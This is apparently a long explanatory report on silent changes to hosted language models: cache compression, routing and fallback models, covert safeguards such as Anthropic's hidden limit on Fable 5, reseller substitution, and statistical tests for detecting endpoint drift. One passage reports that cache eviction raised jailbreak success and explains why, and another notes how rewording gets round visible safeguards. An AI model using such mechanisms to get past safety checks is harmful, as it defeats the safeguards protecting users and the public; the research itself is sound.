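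Eviction can change how a model words its refusals, so a search for common refusal phrases can overstate how much refusals have weakened. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, put 2,048 tokens of filler before each of 200 harmful requests and deleted about 70% of the cache. Qwen2.5-3B's refusal rate fell from 98.0% to 80.5% when measured by phrase search, but barely changed, from 99.0% to 99.5%, when measured by a trained classifier. A human reviewer agreed with the classifier in 53 of 56 disputed cases.

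The effect depended on the method and the prompts. SnapKV caused no drop in refusals, even by the phrase count. On another set of harmful requests, simple eviction lowered the refusal rate measured by the classifier from 97.0% to 92.5%, so some of the drop in refusals there was probably real.

Jailbreaks may be more of a problem. *AnchorKV* (2026) reports that SnapKV raised the success rate of one jailbreak attack from 44.0% to 50.6% and of another from 29.9% to 63.2%. The paper suggests that the story or role-play in a jailbreak attracts attention, so the engine keeps that text and evicts the harmful request that would have triggered a refusal.

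### When the loss is small

An 8-bit cache usually has little effect on benchmark scores if the model tolerates it and the software works correctly. Kübler and colleagues tested the E4M3 format in vLLM on models of 27 to 70 billion parameters. On reasoning tests, both models they tried kept at least 97% of their original scores. On a long-input test, two other models kept 94% to 98%. None of these tests measured refusals, so the results don't conflict with those of Xu and colleagues.

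The good results depended on fixing a fault in the attention kernel for Nvidia's Hopper chips. The kernel lost precision when it added up numbers over a long context. In a test that hides one fact in 128,000 tokens of text, accuracy was 91% with a 16-bit cache and 13% with an 8-bit one. The fix raised the 8-bit accuracy to 89%. Short prompts would probably not have exposed the fault, because the error grew with the length of the context.

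Choosing good scales also helps. *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* (2026) studied a 27-billion-parameter model in which only 16 of 64 layers need a KV cache. An FP8 cache did not measurably change the model's scores on six sets of tasks, but it raised perplexity on 32,000-token texts by 0.13 with 16-bit weights and by 0.41 with 4-bit weights. Calibrating the scales on sample text removed 83% of the 0.41 increase. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) found only a marginal loss of quality with an FP8 cache calibrated on 128 long agent sessions.

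A 4-bit cache can also do well on benchmarks. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report on a family of open-weight models, compares two cache formats for a model with 4-bit weights. Across 35 benchmarks, the median score was 99.52% of the reference with an FP8 cache and 99.36% with a 4-bit one. The reference model used an FP8 cache, so these figures do not measure the loss from reducing the cache from 16 bits to 8.

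Eviction can also look nearly lossless if the engine has the question before it deletes anything. *KV-Compress* (2024) reports up to 8× compression with negligible loss on LongBench, a set of long-document tasks. Chatterjee points out that public long-context benchmarks mostly use one question about a long text. Good results on them are weak evidence of how eviction affects conversations in which the important question comes later.

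### Defaults and commercial use

The main open-source engines do not compress the cache by default. vLLM's *Quantized KV Cache* says the default setting, "auto", uses the model's own number format, and SGLang's *Quantized KV Cache* gives bf16 as the default. But a downloaded model can come with its own default, as the 4-bit Nemotron 3.5 model does with an FP8 cache. If operators choose FP8 in vLLM without calibration, all the scales are set to 1.0.

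Both engines do evict old cache entries when memory runs out, but this is not lossy compression. *Rethinking KV Cache Eviction for Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) explains that they remove the least recently used histories and recompute the missing entries when a request needs them again. Recomputing them takes time and may change the rounding, but the model still has the whole prompt.

Some commercial providers compress the cache. Cloudflare quantizes it for the Kimi and GLM models it hosts and reports "no change in model accuracy" in *Smaller, faster, safer*. For Kimi K2.6, using FP8 instead of bf16 raises the number of tokens Cloudflare can hold in memory from about 686,000 to 1.37 million, according to Bhayani (2026) in *Cloudflare increases LLM concurrency through precision reduction without quality loss*. With the same number of simultaneous requests, bf16 is about 5% to 9% faster per token,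 so a compressed cache doesn't necessarily make answers arrive sooner.

Less is public about closed models, and neither Anthropic's documentation nor the OpenAI employee's statement completely rules out cache compression. Customers can test for the damage that matters to them by putting several rules at the start of a long prompt and checking whether the model still follows each one at the end.

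## Routing, fallback models and changed defaults

Unlike compression, which alters a model's numbers, routing can replace the whole model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), for example, describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights. Mythos 5 is available only to a small number of trusted partners, while Fable 5 is for general use and comes with classifiers, programs that check for dangerous topics. On tests of skills such as exploiting software flaws, Mythos 5 scores far above an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, but Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8 because the classifiers detect the topic and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

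### How a router decides

A router can choose a model based on the content of a request, the customer's account or the server load. To judge content, a classifier typically scores each request, and the router sends the request to a different model if the score exceeds a threshold. The provider can lower that threshold without changing any model, and some customers will then start getting another model's answers.

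Most of the requests that an accurate classifier flags can still be harmless if dangerous ones are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and the classifier flags 95% of dangerous requests and 0.5% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it flags 95 dangerous ones and about 500 harmless ones, so about 84% of the flagged requests are harmless.

Account limits can also trigger a switch. From March 2026, paying ChatGPT users who reached their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking got answers from the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, which they could not select from the menu, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

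Load matters because providers divide their servers into pools. On February 10, 2026, one of the pools serving GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT ran short of capacity, and users got error messages. OpenAI moved servers from other uses to that pool, and briefly assigned some incompatible ones by mistake (OpenAI, 2026). In August 2025, by contrast, Anthropic's router sent requests to the wrong pool, and users got worse answers with no error message to alert them.

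Routing can change behavior more than any numerical optimization. Rounding changes a token mainly when two candidates are nearly tied, whereas a different model gives different probabilities at almost every token. It may also have different knowledge and refuse different requests. The same model with a smaller reasoning budget has the same knowledge but may fail at problems that need many steps.

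Average accuracy can hide a change in routing. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, its substitute answers 60%, and the router sends 5% of requests to the substitute, overall accuracy falls only to 88.5%, which a customer could mistake for noise. But the error rate on the rerouted requests rises from 10% to 40%, and if the router selects requests by topic or account, the same few customers may get most of those errors.

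### ChatGPT's router and thinking times

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, it replaced a menu of models with a system that switched between them automatically. Particle.news' *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5 Faults and Restores GPT-4 Access as Enterprise Demand Soars* reports that a bug sent some queries to weaker models, and that OpenAI apologized and gave paying customers access to the older GPT-4o again. People who tried GPT-5 at launch may therefore have judged it partly on weaker models' answers.

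OpenAI also used the router for safety. If a user seemed to be in acute distress, for example, the router sent that part of the conversation to a reasoning model. On October 3, 2025, OpenAI announced that it had updated GPT-5 Instant, its faster model, to match GPT-5 Thinking's performance in these conversations. From then on, the router sent them to GPT-5 Instant if the user had chosen automatic switching or any non-reasoning model. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

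This routing could override a user's explicit choice. A researcher who selected GPT-4o to study how it responds to people in crisis could have received responses from GPT-5 Instant instead, or from a reasoning model if they had run the same test a month earlier. OpenAI had a good reason to route these conversations, but the name of the selected model was not enough to establish which model the researcher had tested.

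In December 2025, OpenAI removed the router for most ChatGPT users. That left the thinking time, which OpenAI had already changed once. A copy of its September 2025 release notes kept by Devicebase describes a new menu of thinking times for GPT-5, with "Standard" as the default. Plus subscribers' previous default became a separate option called "Extended", so those who did nothing got less thinking than before. OpenAI then made several changes to GPT-5.2 Thinking:

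| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 10, 2026 | Lowered Standard and Light; also lowered Extended by mistake |
| February 3, 2026 | Lowered Standard slightly again |
| February 4, 2026 | Restored Extended |

The mistake lasted 25 days and affected people who had asked for more thinking. OpenAI described all of these changes in a single release note dated February 4. Around that time, an employee wrote on Hacker News that the shorter default times were "now documented". The January cuts therefore appear to have gone unannounced for more than three weeks.

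OpenAI said it made the cuts because users prefer faster answers, and the employee added that saving money was not a goal. That may well be true, since many questions do not need long reasoning. But the release note gave no figures for the cuts, so users could not work out how much they had lost. OpenAI also warned that it adjusts these settings periodically and that they are not comparable across models. Anyone who publishes results for "GPT-5.2 Thinking, Extended" therefore needs to include the date, and ideally how long the model took to answer.

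Defaults other than thinking time can also change. On January 22, 2026, OpenAI changed the system prompt that sets GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality, to make it more conversational. Users who had never chosen a personality got the new one under the same model name.

### Codex requests sent to an older model

In February 2026, OpenAI's cyber safeguards sent some Codex requests to an older model. GPT-5.3-Codex, released on February 5, was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its safety policy. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that classifiers looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cybersecurity. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic but acknowledged that the classifiers might also flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

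OpenAI disclosed the policy before most of its programs could show users when they were affected. At first, only the latest alpha (early test) version of the Codex command-line program showed a notice, but OpenAI promised notices in its other programs within days. Until then, users without a notice had to check their request logs for the name of the model that had answered.

In *Ask HN*, a user reported that Codex had worked normally on the morning of February 12 but became much slower and felt different that afternoon. The user switched on logging and saw that a December 2025 version of GPT-5.2 was answering. The user later reported that it had happened again, even after they verified their identity through OpenAI's program for security work. The user was right that the model had changed, but the cause was a classifier rather than quantization.

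OpenAI initially applied many of these checks to whole accounts, so a flag could affect a user's later, unrelated work. It planned to judge requests individually in most cases. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), both the command-line program and the app showed notices by April, but repeated flags could still lead OpenAI to reroute all of an account's requests. Vaughan also describes dozens of complaints on Codex's public issue tracker about false alarms.

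OpenAI later let users choose whether to switch models. When an additional safety check delays an answer from GPT-5.6, the user can wait or retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model. OpenAI promises that this control "will not silently switch models". Heavy recent use for security or biology can still trigger the check on every request from an account, including unrelated ones, but users who wait are no longer switched to a weaker model.

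### Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard

Anthropic went further in June 2026 by weakening some answers without switching models or telling the user. Fable 5, released on June 9, had visible safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). Another safeguard applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM development". The examples in the original system card, quoted by Willison (2026), were building pretraining pipelines, building the infrastructure to train a model across many machines, and designing AI chips. According to the card, this safeguard would not be visible, and Fable 5 would not fall back to another model.

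Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the card on how the safeguard worked. Anthropic could use several methods:

- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- Steering vectors are lists of numbers that engineers add to a model's activations to push its answers in a particular direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights to change a model's behavior without retraining all of it.

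Anthropic intended to make the model less effective at developing frontier models while keeping it helpful in other ways. A customer could therefore have received a plausible but deliberately weaker answer, correctly labeled as coming from Fable 5. The card had ruled out switching to a less capable model, although Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, describes the original safeguard as such a switch.

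Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have affected roughly 30% or more of their requests. The percentage would be lower if they sent more than the average customer, as AI developers probably do.

Anthropic gave separate reasons for restricting this work and for hiding the restriction. It worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but that ban does little to stop those most willing to break it. The company also told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips.

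Anthropic defended the secrecy by arguing that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust, because people can probe it to find its limits. In a statement that Willison reproduces, the company said an invisible safeguard could be narrower, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives. Secrecy does make a safeguard harder to evade, since someone who gets a mediocre answer instead of a refusal may not realize there is a restriction to get around by rewording the request. But it also leaves honest users unable to tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary mistake.

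Critics objected to both the restriction and the secrecy. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, calling it "appalling" to lose access to leading models in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its own best model for frontier research while weakening it for others, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more concentrated. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, feared that the policy would affect people who use AI to study diseases. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* also raises concerns about academic research.

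Howard's objection applies equally to a visible restriction, so disclosure alone does not answer it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic can legitimately restrict this work but calls hiding the restriction a serious mistake. The case against secrecy is especially strong when researchers are measuring a model's abilities. A researcher who tested how well Fable 5 could help build AI systems might have measured the safeguard's effect and reported that the model was weak, and nothing in the responses would have revealed the error.

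The system card disclosed the policy on page 13 of 319, but a customer who had read that page still could not tell whether the safeguard had affected a particular answer. Someone checking a specific result needs to be told when the policy applies to it.

Anthropic reversed course the next day, apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff", and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. On June 11 it replaced the original description in the system card and recorded the change in a changelog. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The visible version may therefore interrupt more harmless work than the hidden one did, but affected users can report the error or take the task elsewhere.

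### Apps and resellers

Customers who use a model through another company must also trust that company's router. Perplexity, a search service that lets paying subscribers choose among other companies' models, admitted to a case of mislabeling in late 2025. According to remio, which sells its own AI assistant, subscribers began complaining in early November. They had selected models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and suspected they were getting cheaper ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5.

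*Perplexity AI Silent Model Substitution*, by remio, reports that Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said the service intentionally switched models during peak demand, after errors, and sometimes to prevent fraud after heavy use. He said the bug was that the icon under the answer named the wrong model. Perplexity fixed the icon but did not promise to end the fallbacks.

That explanation confirms the main part of the complaint, that some answers came from a model other than the one shown. It does not settle whether Perplexity was trying to save money, as some users suspected. Users asked for a clear warning and a setting to turn fallbacks off, even if that meant waiting or getting an error.

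Other complaints rest on weaker evidence. In *The selected model does not match the actual model being used*, a customer of the programming tool Cursor claimed to be getting Claude Sonnet 3.5 after paying for Opus 4.5. Cursor replied that it never swaps a chosen model. It added that Anthropic's models are all called Claude and that the training data for newer ones includes information about older ones. Google gave a similar reply about its own programming tool in *How can I know what model I'm actually using?*, adding that long system prompts can make a model misidentify itself. Users cannot verify either denial, but both companies are right that asking a model for its name is a poor test.

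Apps may also reroute requests when an outside provider fails. On July 20, 2026, a provider began returning errors for GPT-5.3 Codex in GitHub Copilot, and GitHub (2026) announced that it was automatically rerouting traffic. Rerouting could mean sending requests to another host of the same model or to a different model, and a customer running a test would need to know which.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence of substitution by resellers. They studied "shadow APIs", services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini in places where the developers do not offer it, without documenting where the answers come from. They found 17 of these services, used in 187 research papers, and tested 24 endpoints from three popular ones.

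Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed a test that identifies a model from its answers, and another three differed substantially from the official version. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. That gap is far larger than what any K2-Horizon model lost when quantized to 4 bits, so ordinary quantization is unlikely to explain it.

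A low score could come from a fault or from a substituted model, so Zhang and colleagues report evidence of substitution only where an endpoint's answers matched a specific alternative model. They describe even those matches as support, not proof. The audit did not establish what the operators intended, and its results do not extend to the 14 services it did not test. A reseller that passed could also change models at any time.

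In the safety tests, some endpoints produced less harmful answers than the official model, and others scored almost twice as high for harmfulness. Published jailbreak tests run through such a service could therefore have made the official model look safer or more dangerous than it was.

### Naming the model, announcing the fallback or failing

Providers can name the model in each response, announce each fallback, or return an error so that no other model answers. These remedies would have helped in different cases:

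| Case | Correct model name | Fallback notice | Error instead of fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, February 2026 | Reveals it, in the logs | Reveals it | Prevents it |
| Perplexity, late 2025 | Reveals it | Reveals it | Prevents it |
| ChatGPT's shorter thinking times | No help | No help | No help |
| Fable 5's hidden safeguard | No help | No help | No help |

Naming the model takes little effort and works well in automated logs. But the name has to come from the part of the system that produced the answer, because a label based on the user's selection will be wrong whenever a fallback occurs. Customers also have to trust the provider to report the name accurately. Because the name did not change in the last two cases, a provider would also need to report the reasoning effort and any safeguard that altered the answer.

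A visible notice works for people reading the answers, but programs need the same information in a machine-readable form, such as a field in the response. Anthropic now announces each fallback in its apps and labels the answer with the model that wrote it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the conversation then stays on the less capable model, so one flagged question can affect many harmless ones after it. A user who misses the notice may blame the original model for the fallback model's answers.

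Returning an error is the safest option for measurement, since no answer from the wrong model can enter the results. Anthropic made this the default for Fable 5 on its main developer API, where a blocked request returns a refusal category. Developers can then retry with another model themselves or let Anthropic do so automatically, in which case the response records the fallback. The second model can't use the first one's cache, so it has to process the whole prompt again, and Anthropic credits customers for that cost.

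Errors do more harm to applications that have to keep running. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that OpenAI can cut off API access to a model when it detects enough suspicious activity, and that some customers may get an error partway through an answer. If a customer does not give each user a separate identifier, the whole organization can lose access because of one user's behavior. A company with a public chatbot may prefer a weaker answer to none, but a hospital that has approved only one model may need an error so that no other model answers instead.

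Someone testing a model can turn automatic fallback off and count blocked requests separately from wrong answers. If the service does not allow this, the tester can log the model name in each response and report results for each model. The distinction also matters for a developer's own results. In the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic notes for each evaluation whether it tested Mythos 5 without the safeguards or Fable 5 with them, because a score for one can be badly wrong for the other. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, on the model released in November 2026, states that safeguards still send many cybersecurity and biology queries to less capable models.

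## Monitoring an endpoint against its own past

Anyone who has saved an endpoint's earlier answers can compare them with its answers now. This kind of monitoring needs neither the weights nor the provider's help, and it has five steps:

1. Record a baseline by sending a fixed set of requests and saving the exact requests, the responses and the date.
2. Repeat the requests at different hours and on different days to measure the baseline variation.
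3. Choose a statistical test for comparing new responses with the baseline.
4. Set an alarm threshold that suits the number of tests planned.
5. Confirm any alarm with a second method before acting on it.

The cost of monitoring depends mostly on the choice of test. Rerunning a benchmark, the most familiar option, can cost hundreds of dollars a year, while some more sensitive tests cost a few dollars or less.

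### Repeated benchmarks

Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 77%, and a customer wants an 80% chance of noticing with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to calculate the number of questions each run needs. If the two runs use different questions, it is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.77 \times 0.23)}{0.03^2} \approx 2{,}900.$$

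The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Detecting a drop half as large would take about four times as many questions.

The questions also have to be independent. DROP, a reading test, has many questions about each passage, and Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. Offsetting that increase would take about nine times as many questions.

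Using the same questions in both runs greatly reduces the number needed, because answers that stay the same add no noise. If 10% of answers flip between right and wrong, about 860 questions are enough to detect the same 3-point drop. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparisons in general, since they make a test more powerful without requiring more data.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts a paired test that the statistician McNemar published in 1947. The test counts only flips, which are answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If the model is as accurate as before, each flip is equally likely to go either way. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers flip, 65 from right to wrong and 35 from wrong to right. A fair coin gives 65 or more heads in 100 tosses only 0.2% of the time, so chance is an unlikely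 explanation. An unpaired comparison would show a 3-point drop in accuracy with a standard error of 1.8 points, and could not rule out chance.

On about 20,000 questions, the test detected a drop of 0.3 points when a 70-billion-parameter Llama model used an FP8 cache. The result was only just significant. If the model had not got worse, the chance of a drop at least this large (the p-value) would have been 2.5%. The number of flips alone is poor evidence that a model has got worse. When Kübler and colleagues reran an 8-billion-parameter model with identical settings, 1.3% of its answers flipped, and switching to a different engine or type of GPU flipped up to 2.8% without any significant loss of accuracy.

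They also found a way to shorten the test. They ran the original model ten times at a temperature of 0.3 on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 knowledge questions, and the result was the same every time on 5,604 of them. Dropping those questions nearly halved the test but kept 86% to 89% of the flips that two quantized versions caused. A customer can shorten a test made of questions from their own application in the same way.

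Even a short benchmark is expensive to run often. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that asking 100 algebra questions every hour would cost $332 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. One public tracker that tested five models four times a day closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### Log probability tracking

Some providers return up to 20 log probabilities with a single token, which give more detail than a benchmark that marks each answer right or wrong. Chauvin and colleagues send the one-letter prompt "x", request one token and record the log probabilities returned with it. Longer prompts barely improved detection.

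The log probabilities vary between identical requests, so the method compares averages from two periods. Some tokens appear in one response's list but not in another's. A missing token's log probability can't be higher than the lowest one listed, so the method fills in that value. If m is the number of different tokens seen, and a and b are a token's average log probabilities in the two periods, the test statistic is

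$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left|a_i - b_i\right|.$$

In the earlier example with " Paris", a small change in one logit moved the log probabilities from (−0.41, −1.41, −2.41) to (−0.43, −1.43, −2.23). S is therefore (0.02 + 0.02 + 0.18)/3, or about 0.07.

Whether 0.07 is large depends on the baseline variation, which a permutation test takes into account. The test pools the responses from both periods, shuffles them into two random groups many times, and calculates S for each shuffle. If nothing has changed, the real split into "before" and "after" is equivalent to a random one. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an S at least as large as that of the real split.

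The shuffling requires a minimum sample size. There are only 20 ways to divide six responses into two groups of three, and swapping the groups gives the same S, so the p-value can't fall below 2/20, or 10%. With ten responses in each group there are 184,756 divisions, which is enough. The shuffling also assumes that the responses are interchangeable, so each group should cover a whole day, including busy and quiet hours.

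To measure how well this works, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. It makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it, removing some of its weights or adding random noise to them, in amounts from tiny to severe. They applied it to five open-weight models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and compared three methods, using ten responses to each prompt from before and after each change:

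| Method | AUC | Yearly cost of sending each prompt once an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking, 1 prompt | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing, which compares the text of answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

An AUC of 0.915 means that a test of a changed model gives a higher S than a test of the original about 91.5% of the time. The uncertainty ranges of the top two methods overlap, so the clearest advantage of log probability tracking is its lower price. It was also more sensitive to some small changes. It reliably detected the removal of one weight in 1,024, while the algebra questions reliably detected removal only when it reached one weight in 16.

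TinyChange covers only changes to the weights, so the AUC could be quite different for quantized caches, new chips or edited system prompts. For example, a one-letter prompt puts almost nothing in the KV cache, so this method could easily miss a change in how the cache is compressed.

### Suspected changes by provider

Chauvin and colleagues didn't know when the 189 real endpoints they tracked had actually changed, so they used a strict alarm rule. Every hour, they compared the latest 24 responses with the 24 before them. They counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means the listed tokens' probabilities changed by a typical factor of 2.7. The rule would have missed the change in the " Paris" example, and it may have missed many real changes.

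| Provider | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint-year | Endpoints | Endpoint-years tracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 2.2 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 71 | 13.0 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 14 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0.0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0.0 | 8 | 1.8 |
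| DeepSeek | 0 | 0.0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 37 | 0.86 | 189 | 42.8 |

OpenAI's zero changes across 19 endpoints are unlikely to be luck, because at the average rate for all providers there would have been about six. The result also fits the employee's statement that OpenAI does not change model behavior in its API over time. DeepSeek's zero means little, because it covers one endpoint for about a month. The other rates are rough too, since several depend on one or two changes.

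Thirty-four of the 37 suspected changes affected open-weight models, even though a host can keep serving the same published weights. Two of the 37 appeared on both the free and paid endpoints for the same model, so there were probably about 35 separate events.

When Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the hosts about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, nobody can calculate how many of the 37 were false alarms.

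The method also requires the provider to return log probabilities, which rules it out for models such as GPT-6 Astra. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter returned them. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. This would raise the annual cost of hourly requests from $0.14 to about $1.70, which is still cheap.

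### Border inputs

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, presents B3IT, a method that needs only the first token of each answer. It relies on border inputs, prompts for which two or more tokens are nearly tied as the most likely first token.

A near-tie makes a tiny change visible if the temperature is low. When two tokens compete and the first leads by a logit gap of d, its probability at temperature T is 1/(1 + e^(−d/T)). The table shows what happens to this probability when a change to the model widens the gap by 0.01:

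| Gap | T = 1 | T = 0.1 | T = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 0.01 | 50.0% to 50.2% | 50.0% to 52.5% | 50.0% to 73.1% |
| From 1 to 1.01 | 73.1% to 73.3% | Stays above 99.99% | Stays at 100% |

Detecting the change in the tied prompt at T = 1 would take about 630,000 requests before the change and as many after it, by the same calculation as for benchmarks. At T = 0.01, it would take fewer than 70. For the prompt without a near-tie, a lower temperature makes the change harder to detect, because the model outputs the leading token every time.

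For two tokens, the paper's measure of detectability, the squared signal-to-noise ratio, reduces to

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2 = \frac{p(1-p)\,g^2}{T^2},$$

where p is the leading token's probability and g is how strongly the change moves the gap. With an exact tie, p stays at one half, so the ratio grows without limit as T approaches zero. Without a tie, 1 − p shrinks exponentially, which outweighs the division by T², and the ratio falls to zero.

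Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding can give two tokens the same logit, and baseline variation can then change which one ranks first from one request to the next. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that changing only the batch size changed a 7-billion-parameter model's top token on 1.0% of prompts. B3IT can therefore find border inputs by trial and error. It sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that get more than one answer. With 1,000 prompts, it found at least one border input on 73% of 131 endpoints.

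Border inputs for one model rarely work for another, so the customer has to search again for each model and after each detected change. The method also depends on some baseline variation, so if a host switched to batch-invariant kernels, most border inputs at temperature 0 would probably disappear.

### The support test and its false alarms

The simplest way to use a border input is a support test, which checks for changes in the support, the set of tokens that can come first in the output. The customer samples the prompt 50 times to record its support, then takes a few new samples later. A token that appears in one set of samples but not the other indicates a change. This works because a small change to the model usually breaks the tie between tokens, leaving only one.

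With few new samples, however, a token can be missing by chance. Suppose two tokens are exactly tied, nothing has changed, and the customer takes three new samples. The probability that all three are the same token is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = 25\%.$$

A customer who ran this test once a day would get a false alarm about every four days. An uneven tie is worse, because if one token comes first 90% of the time and the other 10%, three samples will miss one of them 73% of the time.

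Adding prompts helps only if the customer combines their results sensibly. With five exactly tied prompts, raising an alarm whenever any one of them loses a token increases the false-alarm rate to 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. Requiring all five to lose a token reduces the rate to 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%.

The experiments measured how much each token's share had changed, averaged over five prompts. On TinyChange versions of nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly tests costing $2.2 a year. Model Equality Testing, adjusted to run at temperature 0, reached 0.61 at that price and 0.88 at $67 a year. The $2.2 covers a complete test of 15 requests every hour, whereas the $0.14 for log probability tracking covers one request an hour, so collecting ten new responses takes ten hours.

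The researchers also monitored 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below a threshold for at least four days and then above it for at least four. Random variation is unlikely to keep the distance high for that long, but the rule also excludes any fault that lasts only an afternoon.

They found eight changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog for January 29, 2026, when the company redirected Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Two more involved DeepSeek-V3-0324 on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected that model on January 23, so these two hosts may have done something similar, but the evidence is weak because the changelog covers only Together AI's own service.

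Eight changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days is about 2.4 per endpoint-year, nearly three times the rate in the log probability study. The two studies used different endpoints and alarm rules, so the higher rate doesn't show that changes have become more common.

### Behavioral fingerprints

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses the same prompts for every endpoint. This avoids the search for border inputs and lets a customer compare hosts. Each fingerprint takes 800 short requests, usually sent within ten minutes. The system converts the first token of each answer into a list of numbers to measure the distance between two answers.

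To compare an old fingerprint X with a new one Y, it calculates the energy distance for each prompt and adds up the results:

$$E = 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert.$$

The first term is twice the average distance between an old answer and a new one. The other two terms subtract the average distance between two old answers and the average distance between two new ones, so ordinary variation cancels out. A permutation test then gives a p-value.

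Leshin and colleagues changed a model on their own server in five ways while the monitoring system took hourly fingerprints. The system detected each of four changes at the next fingerprint after it was made: a new model family, a new version, a different engine and 8-bit quantization. It needed 18 fingerprints to detect the fifth, a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. It raised no false alarms, but five short trials can't show that its false-alarm rate is low.

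They also monitored several hosts of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. In November 2025, nearly every fingerprint of DeepInfra's endpoint triggered an alarm, while Moonshot's own endpoint triggered none. DeepInfra may have been sending requests to several different configurations. If so, the endpoint was always unstable, and the alarms did not correspond to separate changes.

In December 2025, the system raised an alarm about another host, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. This shows that outsiders can detect a change of hardware alone, and that a host will sometimes explain the change when asked.

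### Thresholds for repeated tests

The usual 5% threshold is far too loose for continuous monitoring. If an unchanged endpoint has a 5% chance of failing each test, hourly tests will produce about 438 false alarms a year. Limiting them to one a year requires a threshold of about 0.01% per test, and keeping to that limit across 100 endpoints requires a threshold a hundred times stricter.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, ran a standard test at the 5% level after every new observation on streams of scores in which nothing changed. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams.

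One solution is an e-value, which works like the winnings from a series of fair bets. The stake starts at 1, and each test is a bet that the endpoint has changed, at odds that give no expected profit if it hasn't. If nothing has changed, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the monitoring lasts, so a customer can check it after every test and raise an alarm at 20. Leshin and colleagues use e-values to combine their fingerprints' p-values. But they compare every new fingerprint with the same baseline, so an unrepresentative baseline could distort all the comparisons.

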